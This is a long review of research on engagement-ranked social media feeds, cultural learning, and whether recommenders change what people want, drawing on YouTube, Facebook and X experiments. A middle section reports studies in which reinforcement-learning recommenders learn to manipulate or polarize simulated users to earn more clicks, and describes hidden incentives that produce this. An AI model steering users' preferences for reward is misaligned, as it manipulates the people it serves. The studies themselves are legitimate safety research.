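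The engagement-ranked feed did not significantly change what participants posted, liked or shared. Kellogg Insight reports that hardly anyone in the study interacted with moralized or toxic posts. A small effect would therefore have been hard to detect, but the lack of interaction also suggests that most users don't readily imitate the hostility they see.

The experiment was a better test of norm learning than of reinforcement. It changed what participants read, but their posts still went mostly to people outside the study, so an outraged post would have earned about as many likes as before.

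Bluesky's users also lean left, and norms may take longer than eight weeks to change. Neither account of the experiment reports whether participants changed their own views of what was acceptable. Brady led the Twitter research and also co-wrote the studies with simulated feeds, so a replication by an unconnected team would be especially useful.

### Popular images and cautious edits

People who copy what is popular may have less reason to try something new. Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues tested this in *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets*, using 1,008 participants and small black-and-white images. They set up 128 separate collections, each starting with one image. A participant looked at up to twelve of the latest images in a collection, chose one, changed between 1 and 24 of its 256 pixels and added the result to the collection. Participants were trying to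 make images that later participants would choose.

In half of the collections, participants could see how often others had chosen each image. Each had a counterpart that started with the same image but hid its popularity. The experiment ran for sixty rounds.

| Result | Popularity shown | Popularity hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Choices attributed to an image's popularity | 26.3% | 5.1% |
| Choices attributed to chance | 25.7% | 43.0% |
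| Average share of pixels that differed between two images | 16.5% | 19.1% |
| Edits that turned an image into something else | 22% | 25% |
| Edits that extended an existing pattern | 23% | 20% |

When participants could see popularity, the collections became less varied and took longer to move away from their starting images. Success was also less evenly spread. The first two rows come from a statistical model of participants' choices, which suggests that participants mostly used popularity in place of random choice rather than in place of judgements about the images.

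Participants also made smaller changes to the images they chose. Separate raters judged the images from these collections less aesthetic and less creative for most of the experiment. In the last twelve rounds the gap narrowed and may have reversed, though the evidence for a reversal is weak. Gautheron and colleagues suggest that large edits help while images are crude, because most changes improve them, but that small edits are safer once images are good, because most changes then make them worse.

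If the same holds for norms, popularity could help preserve a good norm and delay the replacement of a bad one. But nobody had to live by the images, and participants never learned how well their own had done. The experiment displayed popularity counts but did not rank the images. Gautheron and colleagues cite two studies that found no bias towards popular content on Twitter, but think such a bias could arise on platforms where producers have more at stake.

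### Copying from neighbours and from an algorithm

Czaplicka, Baumann and Rahwan (2024), in *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture*, simulated 100 people, or agents, who build up skills over time. Each agent can copy a skill from a neighbour, get one from an algorithm or try to invent one. Skills come in levels, and an agent can learn only one skill per level before moving up. Each agent has 1,000 units of effort. An attempt to invent takes 10 units, copying from a neighbour takes 5 and a recommendation from the algorithm takes 1.

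The algorithm has access to every skill that any agent has invented and recommends the most valuable one at the agent's next level. An agent tries to invent only when it has found nothing to copy. The researchers varied how often agents used the algorithm instead of copying their neighbours.

The more agents relied on the algorithm, the higher the skill levels they reached, but the fewer different skills they invented. The total value of their skills was highest when they used both sources. It peaked when agents had one neighbour on average and used the algorithm about 70% of the time. Agents with more neighbours did best with less help from the algorithm, because they had plenty to copy.

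Suppose the first skill anyone invents at some level is worth 4, while an undiscovered one at the same level is worth 50. If everyone relies on the algorithm, all the agents who reach that level next learn the skill worth 4 and move on. If some agents instead ask neighbours who have nothing to teach them, they have to invent a skill themselves, and one of them may find the skill worth 50. The algorithm can then recommend it to everyone who comes later.

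The algorithm in this model recommends what is most useful rather than what people are most likely to react to. An engagement-ranked feed could therefore reduce variety in the same way without spreading better skills. Czaplicka and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out biases such as ranking by engagement, and that real algorithms change in response to their users.

### Faster spread and slower invention

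Ranking could make existing ideas spread faster but new ones appear less often. Suppose that 100 people each post once a week, 20 of them try something new, and one new idea in a hundred is a lasting improvement. On average, an improvement then appears every five weeks, and each takes ten weeks to catch on. If the platform starts ranking posts by engagement, an improvement might catch on in two weeks, but 15 of the 20 experimenters might imitate what is already popular instead. Improvements would then appear only every twenty weeks on average.

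This group's fashions would change faster, but over several years it would have fewer improvements to choose from. Someone watching the fashions might still conclude that its culture was evolving faster. If the group chose among moral norms instead, it could move quickly between familiar positions and rarely come up with a new one.

Slowing the invention of new values does little to protect people from the values that critics of engagement ranking worry about. Contempt for opponents and pride in one's own group are old, so a feed can spread them without anyone inventing them. If people stopped experimenting, it would hinder new ways of settling disagreements more than it would hinder these old values.

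Real feeds may also encourage invention in ways the image experiment could not. Its participants saw every recent image in their small collection, so unknown contributors always had a chance of being seen. On a large platform, a feed like TikTok's gives unknown authors that chance, which may lead more people to try something unusual, even if successful posts then attract many imitators.

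## YouTube and the claim that recommenders change what people want

In the experiments on norms, whatever people learned from a feed was a side effect of ranking by predicted reactions. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made a stronger claim in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He argued that, for a system rewarded for clicks, "the solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable" rather than to find items the user likes. In his account, people with extreme political views click more predictably, so making people more extreme increases the system's reward. He listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

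If Russell is right, recommenders both select among cultural variants and change the tastes that determine which variants do well. This would be a preference shift, a change in what a person wants caused by what the recommender showed her. It could happen without anyone copying anyone else.

*Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Russell's passage and asks for evidence. Its writer accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change what people want, but doubts that today's systems do. Doing so is hard, so the writer expects any gain from it to be tiny compared with noise and with the gain from showing people what they already like.

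### When changing the user pays

In a made-up example, a platform makes two recommendations to a person who clicks on half of the cooking videos it shows her and 30% of the political ones. Seeing one political video raises her chance of clicking on the next one to 80%.

| Recommendations | Expected clicks, first video | Expected clicks, second video | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking, then cooking | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
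| Cooking, then politics | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Politics, then cooking | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Politics, then politics | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

A recommender that maximizes only the next click recommends cooking to her twice. One that maximizes total clicks recommends politics first, because that loses 0.2 clicks now but gains 0.3 later.

Reinforcement learning can produce the second kind of recommender. It trains a system by trial and error to maximize its total reward over a series of actions. Designers usually make later rewards count for less by multiplying them by a discount factor, γ (gamma), between 0 and 1. In the example, steering her towards politics gives a higher total reward if 0.3 + 0.8γ is more than 0.5 + 0.5γ, or when γ is above two-thirds. Researchers call a system with a γ of zero "myopic".

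Whether steering gets more clicks also depends on the number of recommendations. Suppose one political video raised her chance of clicking on later ones only to 60%. If later clicks count as much as earlier ones, steering her would get fewer expected clicks than not steering over two recommendations, the same number over three, and more over four or more. A system therefore gains from a weak influence on people only if it counts clicks far enough ahead.

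Russell's claim can follow for a recommender trained by reinforcement learning on long-run engagement, or for a chatbot trained that way on user feedback, but not for a system that predicts the next click. X's formula is closer to a next-click predictor, since it scores each post by the reactions it is likely to get. But companies have a reason to look further ahead because, according to *Ranking by engagement* (2023), platform leaders care most about keeping users over the long run and treat engagement as a means to that end.

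A recommender may change what people want even when it has no incentive to do so. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, analysed an algorithm that assumes each person's tastes are fixed, and paired it with simulated people whose tastes drift towards whatever it recommends. The algorithm divides its recommendations between items that have done well and items it knows less about. When it favoured the items that had done well more heavily, it could polarize the population. The model assumed that tastes drift, so the result doesn't show how fast real tastes move.

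### Incentives that a designer doesn't see

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* why keeping a recommender myopic may not be enough to prevent it from changing what users want. They call an incentive "hidden" if a learning system behaves as though the incentive were absent. Changing the training method can reveal the incentive, even if the reward stays the same.

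They tested this with a game in which a program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses half a point now and gains one point in the next round. A program averages zero points per round if it always cooperates and −0.5 if it always defects. A myopic program should still defect because it ignores the next round, and ordinary myopic programs almost always did.

Krueger and colleagues then trained many such programs side by side. At intervals, they replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth, making small random changes to the copies' settings. Many of the programs now learned to cooperate, although each one still trained only on its immediate reward. Those that happened to cooperate scored better later on, so the training process copied them.

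In a simulated news service, showing users an article made them more interested in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. The same copying procedure made the recommender's predictions accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further, and the mix of users change faster. A recommender can become more accurate without changing anyone's tastes, by driving away people who are hard to predict. An analyst who looked only at the users who stayed could easily conclude that the recommender had changed their interests.

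The copying procedure resembles something companies do. A platform might try several versions of its ranking for some months and keep the one that retains the most users. Even if every version were myopic, the winner could be the one that changed its users most. Krueger and colleagues did not study such a process in a real company, and their simulated readers changed their interests because the researchers had programmed them to. They also tested a remedy, rotating programs between groups of users so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. It worked well in the simple games and poorly in the news service.

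### Polarizing people before pleasing them

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) tested whether a recommender would learn to polarize people when given the chance. They define a recommender as exploiting "user tampering" if its training would have produced different recommendations had recommendations not affected people's later preferences.

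Kasirzadeh and Evans's program recommended 30 items to each simulated user, drawn from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user began by clicking on 40% of left-wing items and 10% of the others. Each right-wing item made her more likely to click on left-wing ones afterwards, up to 75%. They based this rule on research in which seeing a lot of opposing content hardened people's views, though they stress that their version is greatly simplified.

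The program used Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation. For left-wing users, roughly the first quarter of its recommendations were left-wing and centrist items, which revealed the users' leaning. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing items, which these users rarely clicked on but which polarized them. After that it showed left-wing items, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It couldn't polarize centrists, so it showed them what they liked.

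The strategy earned about as many clicks as a crude rule that Kasirzadeh and Evans tested for comparison, which picks sources at random for the first third of the session and then sticks with whichever has done best. The rule's random choices will have polarized some users by accident, though. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training kept arriving at the polarizing strategy when a safer one was about as good. Their result also gives some support to the sceptic on the Effective Altruism Forum, because changing people gained very little even in a simulation built to make it easy.

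### Choosing a baseline for legitimate change

People's tastes change all the time, often for good reasons, so anyone who wants to stop recommenders from shifting preferences has to decide which changes to object to. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which Russell co-wrote, proposes comparing the changes a recommender causes with changes that designers consider safe.

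Carroll and colleagues first train a model on records of what people saw and chose, so that it can predict how their tastes would develop under a recommender nobody has launched yet. They then estimate how much people would value the items they choose under that recommender if their tastes had developed in a safe way instead. They tried two versions of "safe" tastes, the ones people started with and the ones they would have developed if the recommender had picked items at random.

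In the simulation, people become more predictable if their tastes shift to certain areas, which creates an incentive for a recommender to cause those shifts. The penalized system in the table had to score well on engagement and on the two safe standards.

| How the researchers valued people's choices | Myopic | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| By their tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
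| By their initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By their tastes under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning got 31% more engagement than the myopic recommender, but the items people ended up choosing had slightly negative value when judged by their initial tastes.

The penalty reduces engagement by about 30% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight. Few platforms would voluntarily accept a loss that large. The reduction is only about 8% compared with the myopic recommender, so a company that has not yet adopted long-run optimization would give up much less.

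Neither baseline is satisfactory. Using initial tastes as the standard makes any change suspicious, even when a person discovers jazz and comes to love it. Random recommendations allow for some development, but they aren't neutral either, because they reflect whatever the platform stocks. In the simulation, they also moved people's tastes, in the opposite direction from the other recommenders. Carroll and colleagues would ideally ask how a person's tastes would change if she knew about all the available content and had full control over her own development, but there is no data on this because nobody meets those conditions.

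Kasirzadeh and Evans raise a practical problem with freezing a person's tastes. If she becomes interested in politics through her friends, a recommender that relies on her old tastes will keep leaving out what she now wants. Asking her whether she approves of a change doesn't settle the matter, because what she wants on reflection may have changed along with her impulses.

Krueger and colleagues suggest the more modest aim of removing a system's incentive to change people, rather than rewarding it for keeping them the same. They don't want to stop good arguments or evidence from changing people's minds, and their approach avoids having to list the legitimate changes in advance. Removing the incentive doesn't prevent side effects such as the drift that Lankireddy and colleagues modelled, which can occur without it.

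All of these results come from simulations in which the researchers decided how recommendations affect people. They show that a learning system can find and use such an influence, but they can't show how strong it is in real people. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

### YouTube's ranking and its critics

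YouTube has attracted more of this suspicion than any other platform. In 2012 it switched from optimizing for predicted clicks to optimizing for expected watch time. This changed which videos it rewarded, but watch time on the next video is still a short-run target. The later move towards reinforcement learning matters more for Russell's claim. Carroll and colleagues cite published work on this approach, led by YouTube, Meta and others, and say it considerably improved the performance of real systems.

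The incentive may therefore have existed on YouTube. Its strength would depend on how far ahead the system counted rewards. If the system counted only the rest of a viewing session, it could gain from getting someone absorbed in a topic for the evening, but not from changing their politics over a year.

In 2019 YouTube changed its recommendations to spread less "borderline" content, meaning videos that come close to breaking its rules. Most of the careful studies use data from after that change, so they can't rule out that the earlier system did more harm. Many of the most alarming accounts of YouTube's effects appeared while the earlier system was in use.

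Those accounts mix two ideas that Liu, Hu and colleagues separate in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025). In a filter bubble, a person gets more of what she already agrees with. In a rabbit hole, the recommendations also become more extreme as she keeps watching. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani complain in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”* (2023) that almost every paper defines these terms in its own way.

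### Who watches extreme videos

An influential early study by Ribeiro and colleagues, as Liu and colleagues describe it, collected more than 330,000 videos from 349 channels and traced nearly six million people who commented on them. People who commented on moderately radical channels were more likely to comment later on "alt-right" ones. A rabbit hole would produce this pattern, but so would people whose views were hardening for other reasons and who went looking for stronger material.

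*Systematic review*, a survey of research on YouTube and problematic content, describes a study that used a browser plug-in to record participants' browsing. In that study, 9.2% of participants had watched at least one video from an extremist channel, and 22.1% had watched one from the "Alternative Influence Network". The larger figure is hard to interpret because that network ranges from white nationalists to ordinary conservatives and libertarians.

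Chen and colleagues combined a national sample with browser plug-ins in a 2023 study. According to Liu and colleagues, Chen's team found that few people watched alternative or extreme channels, and that those who did were more likely to hold hostile sexist attitudes and tended to subscribe to the channels they watched. Subscribers can find a channel's new videos without a recommendation, but the data can't show how they first found the channel, and a recommendation may have led them to it.

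A small share of users can still be a large number of people. Paul's *YouTube's extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow* puts YouTube's regular users in the United States at about 247 million, and cites researchers who warn that even low levels of amplification can do damage across so many users over time. If recommendations drew one in a thousand of those users into extremism, that would be 247,000 people, and a survey of 2,000 users would include about two of them.

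### Bots with real people's histories

*Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* reports an audit in which automated accounts, which have no preferences of their own, simulated users of different political leanings and followed YouTube's recommendations. On a scale from −1 (far left) to +1 (far right), the recommendations for very left-wing accounts moved from −0.75 to −0.79 as the accounts followed them, and those for very right-wing accounts moved from +0.77 to +0.79. These accounts were deep in a filter bubble from the start, and their recommendations became only slightly more extreme.

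This audit doesn't show what a real person would have watched without the recommendations. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, drew on the browsing records of 87,988 Americans from October 2021 to December 2022. They selected 125 viewing histories and deliberately included many far-right ones, although such histories made up only 1.12% of the total.

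For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the real person had chosen. The other three followed recommendations by fixed rules: one always took the top video in the sidebar, one picked from the sidebar at random, and one picked from the homepage at random.

The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied the person. The gap was widest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. The gap didn't change with the number of videos watched, though it should have if the recommendations were becoming steadily more extreme. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate news. Far-right videos essentially disappeared from their sidebars within about 30 videos but remained longer on the homepage.

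This is strong evidence that YouTube's recommendations in 2021 and 2022 did not, on average, push partisan viewers towards more partisan videos, but weaker evidence about where those viewers' preferences came from. Hosseinmardi and colleagues treat the gap between a person's choices and the recommendations as a measure of her preference. If several years of earlier recommendations had helped to form that preference, the method would still attribute it to her. The bots also can't show whether recommendations change people's views, because bots have no views.

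### Attitudes after half an hour

To test attitudes directly, Liu and colleagues built a video site that looked like YouTube, filled it with real YouTube videos and recommendations, and ran four experiments with 8,883 participants in total. The videos were about gun control or the minimum wage.

In three of the experiments, participants answered a survey and came back a week later to watch a first video. They could then choose each following video from four recommendations, up to five videos in total. For some participants, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched, while for others the recommendations were split evenly. In the fourth experiment, participants watched a sequence that either stayed equally extreme or became more so. Sessions lasted 15 to 30 minutes, with an average of 23 according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic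 experiments on YouTube*.

The slant of the recommendations changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but it had no detectable polarizing effect on their attitudes. The choice of first video did affect moderates, which suggests that the surveys could detect at least some influence.

Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation assumes that opposing content hardens people's views. If this happened quickly, participants with balanced recommendations should have become more polarized than the others, because they had more opposing videos to choose from. Liu and colleagues saw little sign of this.

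Liu and colleagues made their slanted recommendations more one-sided than YouTube's own, which partly answers the worry about the system before 2019. They acknowledge that their experiments can't rule out effects of long exposure or effects on a small group of susceptible people. They also cite a longer experiment with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users. Nudging the recommendation algorithm towards balanced news changed what these users watched but had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

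### Learning a taste or acquiring one

In the two-step example, a person's chance of clicking on political videos rose from 30% to 80% after she saw one. The video may have changed what she wants, or she may have liked political videos all along without knowing it. Or the platform may just have found a better political channel for her. The click records would look the same in all three cases.

A change in what a recommender shows people can easily be mistaken for a change in what they want. Luo (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a field experiment in which a short-video platform ran a "sleep reminder" campaign to reduce late-night use. Late-night engagement instead rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and the effects lasted for weeks after the campaign ended. Luo attributes the lasting effects mostly to a change in the recommender, not to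 a new habit among users. In this explanation, the campaign exposed people to content the recommender would not normally have shown them, their reactions revealed an existing demand, and the recommender adjusted.

People can also be wrong about their own tastes. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) presents a mathematical theory in which people work out what they like from what they have consumed. More experience doesn't always help, because the experience has to be varied in the right way. If every science video a person sees is solemn, she may conclude that she dislikes science when she only dislikes solemnity, and more videos of the same kind won't correct her. A feed with too little variety could therefore keep her from videos she would enjoy without changing her preferences, and judging the feed against the baseline of her initial tastes would not reveal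 the problem.

Other recent experiments are large enough to study preference shifts but measure something else. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a five-week test on Netflix with eight groups of about a million users each. Netflix showed each group more of one category, such as series or unscripted programmes, in place of other titles. This measures how much prominence affects what people choose. Someone who watches a series because Netflix displays it prominently may go back to films once the display changes.

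*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) comes closer to the random baseline that Carroll and colleagues proposed. In this experiment, a social media platform personalized recommendations as usual for one group and based them on randomly generated preferences for another. But these random preferences were not typical of the platform's users, so the second group also saw posts that were less popular. Any difference between the groups could come from the loss of personalization or from the lower popularity of the posts.

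A direct test of preference shift would need one more stage, in which researchers returned everyone to the same recommendations after months of different ones and checked whether their choices still differed some weeks later. They would also have to let everyone sample the content beforehand, so that people who merely discovered a taste didn't count as having changed. No field study published since 2025 appears to have done all of this.

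### Why half an hour can't settle the question

Suppose a slanted feed moves people's views by 0.01 standard deviations a week. In an experiment with 2,000 people in each group, chance alone often produces differences of up to about 0.06 standard deviations, so the experiment would be very unlikely to detect a week's effect, let alone that of one session. Researchers would need roughly 157,000 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the week's effect.

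Whether such a small effect matters depends on how much of it lasts. If the weekly changes added up, they would reach 0.52 standard deviations in a year, a large change in a population's politics. If half of the accumulated change wore off each week, the total would never exceed 0.02, however long people kept watching. A null result from a short experiment fits both cases equally well, so it neither rules out slow change nor gives a reason to expect it.

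A longer experiment has a different problem, because the recommender keeps learning during the test. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) warns that the effect a company measures can therefore differ from the effect of giving the new version to everyone. A year-long trial would have to track both the people and the software, since either could change.

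## Experiments that changed the feeds of Facebook, Instagram and X users

Three teams have changed real users' feeds for between a week and three months and then asked those users about their politics. One team worked with Meta during the 2020 US election, and the other two studied X without the company's help. Their results look contradictory. The Facebook and Instagram users' attitudes did not measurably change. One X experiment changed people's opinions on current issues but not their feelings towards the parties, while the other did change those feelings.

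### A chronological feed during the 2020 election

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave a random sample of consenting users a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, covering the end of the campaign, the vote and the dispute over the result.

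People with the chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on the platforms than those who kept the ranked feed. According to the researchers' press release, reproduced in Scimex's *Facebook and Instagram 'echo chambers' may not be driving our political polarisation*, participants with the ranked feed spent 73% more time per day than the average US user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more.

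What they saw changed too:

| Content | Share of Facebook feeds | Change with chronological feed | Share of Instagram feeds | Change with chronological feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | No decrease |

Facebook's ranking showed users more insults than a chronological feed did, but fewer posts from untrustworthy sources.

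Despite these changes, surveys found no significant difference in affective polarization, in how far apart people stood on issues, in political knowledge or in the other main attitudes. The samples were large enough that the margin of error for affective polarization was only about 0.03 standard deviations in either direction. If the weekly shifts of 0.01 standard deviations in the earlier example of a slanted feed had accumulated, they would have reached 0.06 after six weeks, and the experiment would probably have detected them. It could have missed shifts that kept fading.

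The experiment also measured only the combined effect of several changes. Seeing more politics and more dubious news might harden people's views, while seeing fewer insults and spending less time on Facebook might soften them. If these effects were of similar size, they would have cancelled out.

The same project tested reshares, which Facebook's 2018 formula had rewarded heavily. Researchers removed all reshared posts from some people's feeds for three months. Political news in those feeds fell by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources fell by 30.6%, but polarization did not change. People also knew less about the news, which Guess attributes to more reshared material coming from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones. Another experiment reduced posts from like-minded sources and also found no measurable effect on attitudes.

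Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic side of the project, said they didn't know why attitudes had stayed the same. The treatment may have been too short, the platforms may already have shaped people's attitudes over many years, or people may get too much of their political information elsewhere.

### Facebook's emergency measures

Meta changed its ranking during the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the company introduced 63 "break-glass" measures, temporary changes meant to limit false claims of voter fraud around the election. The control group kept the ranked feed, so for part of the experiment the researchers were comparing the chronological feed with this temporary ranking rather than Facebook's usual one.

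Using separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views that went to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% after the election. Guess and colleagues had reported 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency measures caused the entire 24% drop and applied throughout the experiment, then without them the ranked feed would still have contained about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, roughly half the reported difference.

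The correction could be smaller because the drop began only about six weeks into the experiment, or larger because a surge of false election stories may have hidden part of the measures' effect. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues used an outside organization's ratings of news outlets, while Guess and colleagues counted posts by users whom others had reported at least twice.

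Guess and colleagues published a reply alongside the criticism. Their original paper had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results, but it did not report the emergency measures. Courthouse News reported that Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told the editor of *Science* that Facebook had publicly announced changes to its algorithm but that the researchers had not discussed them widely.

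The measures' effect on the attitude results is harder to estimate. If they made the ranked feed less inflammatory, the experiment may have understated how Facebook's ordinary ranking affects people. But Bagchi and colleagues measured exposure to news outlets, not attitudes, and Meta has not disclosed exactly when most of the measures began. They also warn that a company that knows researchers are studying it could alter its ranking to look better. The researchers who ran the experiments on X avoided that risk by working without the company, although X could still have changed its ranking for other reasons during the experiments.

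### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used a setting that let X users choose between the ranked For You feed and the chronological Following feed. In summer 2023 they recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each person one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final sample was 4,965 people, and 85% of them said they used their assigned feed always or most of the time.

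About three-quarters of participants had been using the ranked feed before the experiment. The study tested the effect of switching the algorithm off for them, and of switching it on for the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed.

| Result after seven weeks | Chronological throughout | Switched to ranked | Ranked throughout | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans consider important | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
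| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed at least one conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on raised the priority people gave to issues such as inflation, immigration and crime by 4.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.7). An index of all the questions about policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations (0.04 to 0.21) in a conservative direction. A combined measure of party identity and affective polarization did not change, and the estimate was close to zero.

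Switching the algorithm off did not undo the shift. The priority people gave to conservative issues rose by 0.9 points, with a margin of error of about two points, whereas fully reversing the effect of switching the algorithm on would have lowered it by about 4.7 points.

To explain this, Gauthier and colleagues looked at whom people followed. The ranked feed showed more posts from political activists and cut news organizations' share from 27% to 11%. People who switched to this feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts would still appear if those people later went back to a chronological feed. The researchers checked what participants' chronological feeds would have contained at the end of the experiment. Conservative accounts' share of posts would have been about 60% higher for people who had spent seven weeks on the ranked feed than for those who had never left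 the chronological one.

The ranked feed had probably already influenced many of the choices its long-time users made about whom to follow. When the experiment switched these users to the chronological feed, they saw more posts from news organizations but kept following the same activists. *Machine culture* described how a recommender can alter the network through which people learn from one another, and this experiment offers evidence that X's ranking altered that network within two months.

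The table also gives some evidence on whether small effects keep adding up. People who had used the ranked feed all along were about as conservative on these questions as people who had just spent seven weeks on it. If the feed pushed its users a little further every week, the long-time users should have been much more conservative. This comparison is weaker than the others because the researchers did not randomly assign people's original feeds, but it is consistent with a shift that happens early and then levels off.

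Because participants' initial feeds were not randomly assigned, it is uncertain why switching the algorithm on and switching it off had different effects. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated, and used X more for news. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but these people may also have had more independent personalities or a stronger wish to control what they read, which the survey did not measure. The data on which accounts people followed come from the 2,387 participants who shared their account names, only 556 of whom had started on the chronological feed.

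Republicans and independents accounted for most of the effect, while Democrats' views hardly moved, although the sample was too small for a firm comparison. The ranked feed seems to have shifted views most among people who were already receptive to conservative messages, as we would expect if Acerbi is right to be sceptical about persuasion.

A change in policy priorities also does not necessarily mean a change in values. A person who reads about crime for seven weeks may come to see it as a more urgent problem while caring about fairness, freedom and safety as much as before. Her opinion of a foreign president may change because she has learned new claims about him, true or false. These results show that ranking can influence political opinion, but they only partly support the third premise of the selection argument, which is about what people think is right.

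### Moving hostile posts up and down

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes the other experiment on X, which changed the position of particular posts and left the rest of the ranking alone. The researchers built a browser extension that intercepted a person's For You feed, sent it to a language model for scoring and rearranged it before the person saw it, which added about three seconds when they first opened the feed.

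*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, defines the targeted posts using eight attitudes that previous research had identified as threats to democracy, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence, opposition to bipartisan cooperation and biased judgement of facts. The extension moved a political post only if it expressed at least four of the eight.

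The 1,256 participants were Democrats and Republicans who used X during the 2024 presidential campaign and already saw at least some politics in their feeds. For three days the researchers only observed. Over the following week, one group saw far fewer hostile posts and another saw more, and each had a control group with unaltered feeds. The extra posts came from other participants' feeds and matched the reader's political side, so a Democrat saw more attacks on Republicans.

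| Outcome, compared with the control group | Fewer hostile posts (727 people) | More hostile posts (529 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party the day after the experiment, out of 100 | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth in surveys inside the feed | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Anger in surveys inside the feed, out of 100 | −5.05 | +5.13 |
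| Sadness in surveys inside the feed, out of 100 | −3.68 | +4.38 |

Participants probably weren't just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, because 74% said they had noticed no effect of the extension on their experience of X, and others guessed at changes that had not happened. The effects on warmth did not differ detectably between Democrats and Republicans.

The researchers calculated that a two-degree change in feelings towards the other party equals about three years of the long-run rise in affective polarization in the United States. This comparison describes the size of the effect and does not mean that a quieter week on X lastingly reverses three years of polarization. The researchers surveyed participants the day after the experiment ended, and the differences in anger and sadness had already disappeared when participants looked back over the week.

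Seeing fewer hostile posts warmed people's feelings by as much as seeing more cooled them, although the reduction was much larger than the increase. Participants viewed 158 posts per day on average, and hostile posts made up about 10.6% of their feeds before the experiment, or roughly 17 posts a day. Cutting exposure by 91% removed about 15 of these, while raising it by 23% added about four. Perhaps an extra attack from one's own side has more effect than an ordinary hostile post. But the confidence intervals are wide enough that the true effects could differ a great deal, so the similarity is too uncertain to support a theory.

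Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in likes, reposts or time spent on X when they moved the posts. They suggest that a platform could reduce such content without much harm to its business. They also found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts did not get more than moderate ones. The experiment shows that this content affects people's feelings, but not how much of it X's own ranking adds to feeds.

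### How all three results can be true

Sample size can't explain why affective polarization changed among Piccardi's participants but not among Facebook's users. One standard deviation of affective polarization in US surveys is roughly 23 degrees, so the two-degree effect on X is about 0.09 standard deviations. The Facebook experiment had a margin of error of 0.03 standard deviations and should have detected an effect of that size. The two experiments measured affective polarization slightly differently, but that is unlikely to explain why Facebook's experiment missed an effect three times its margin of error.

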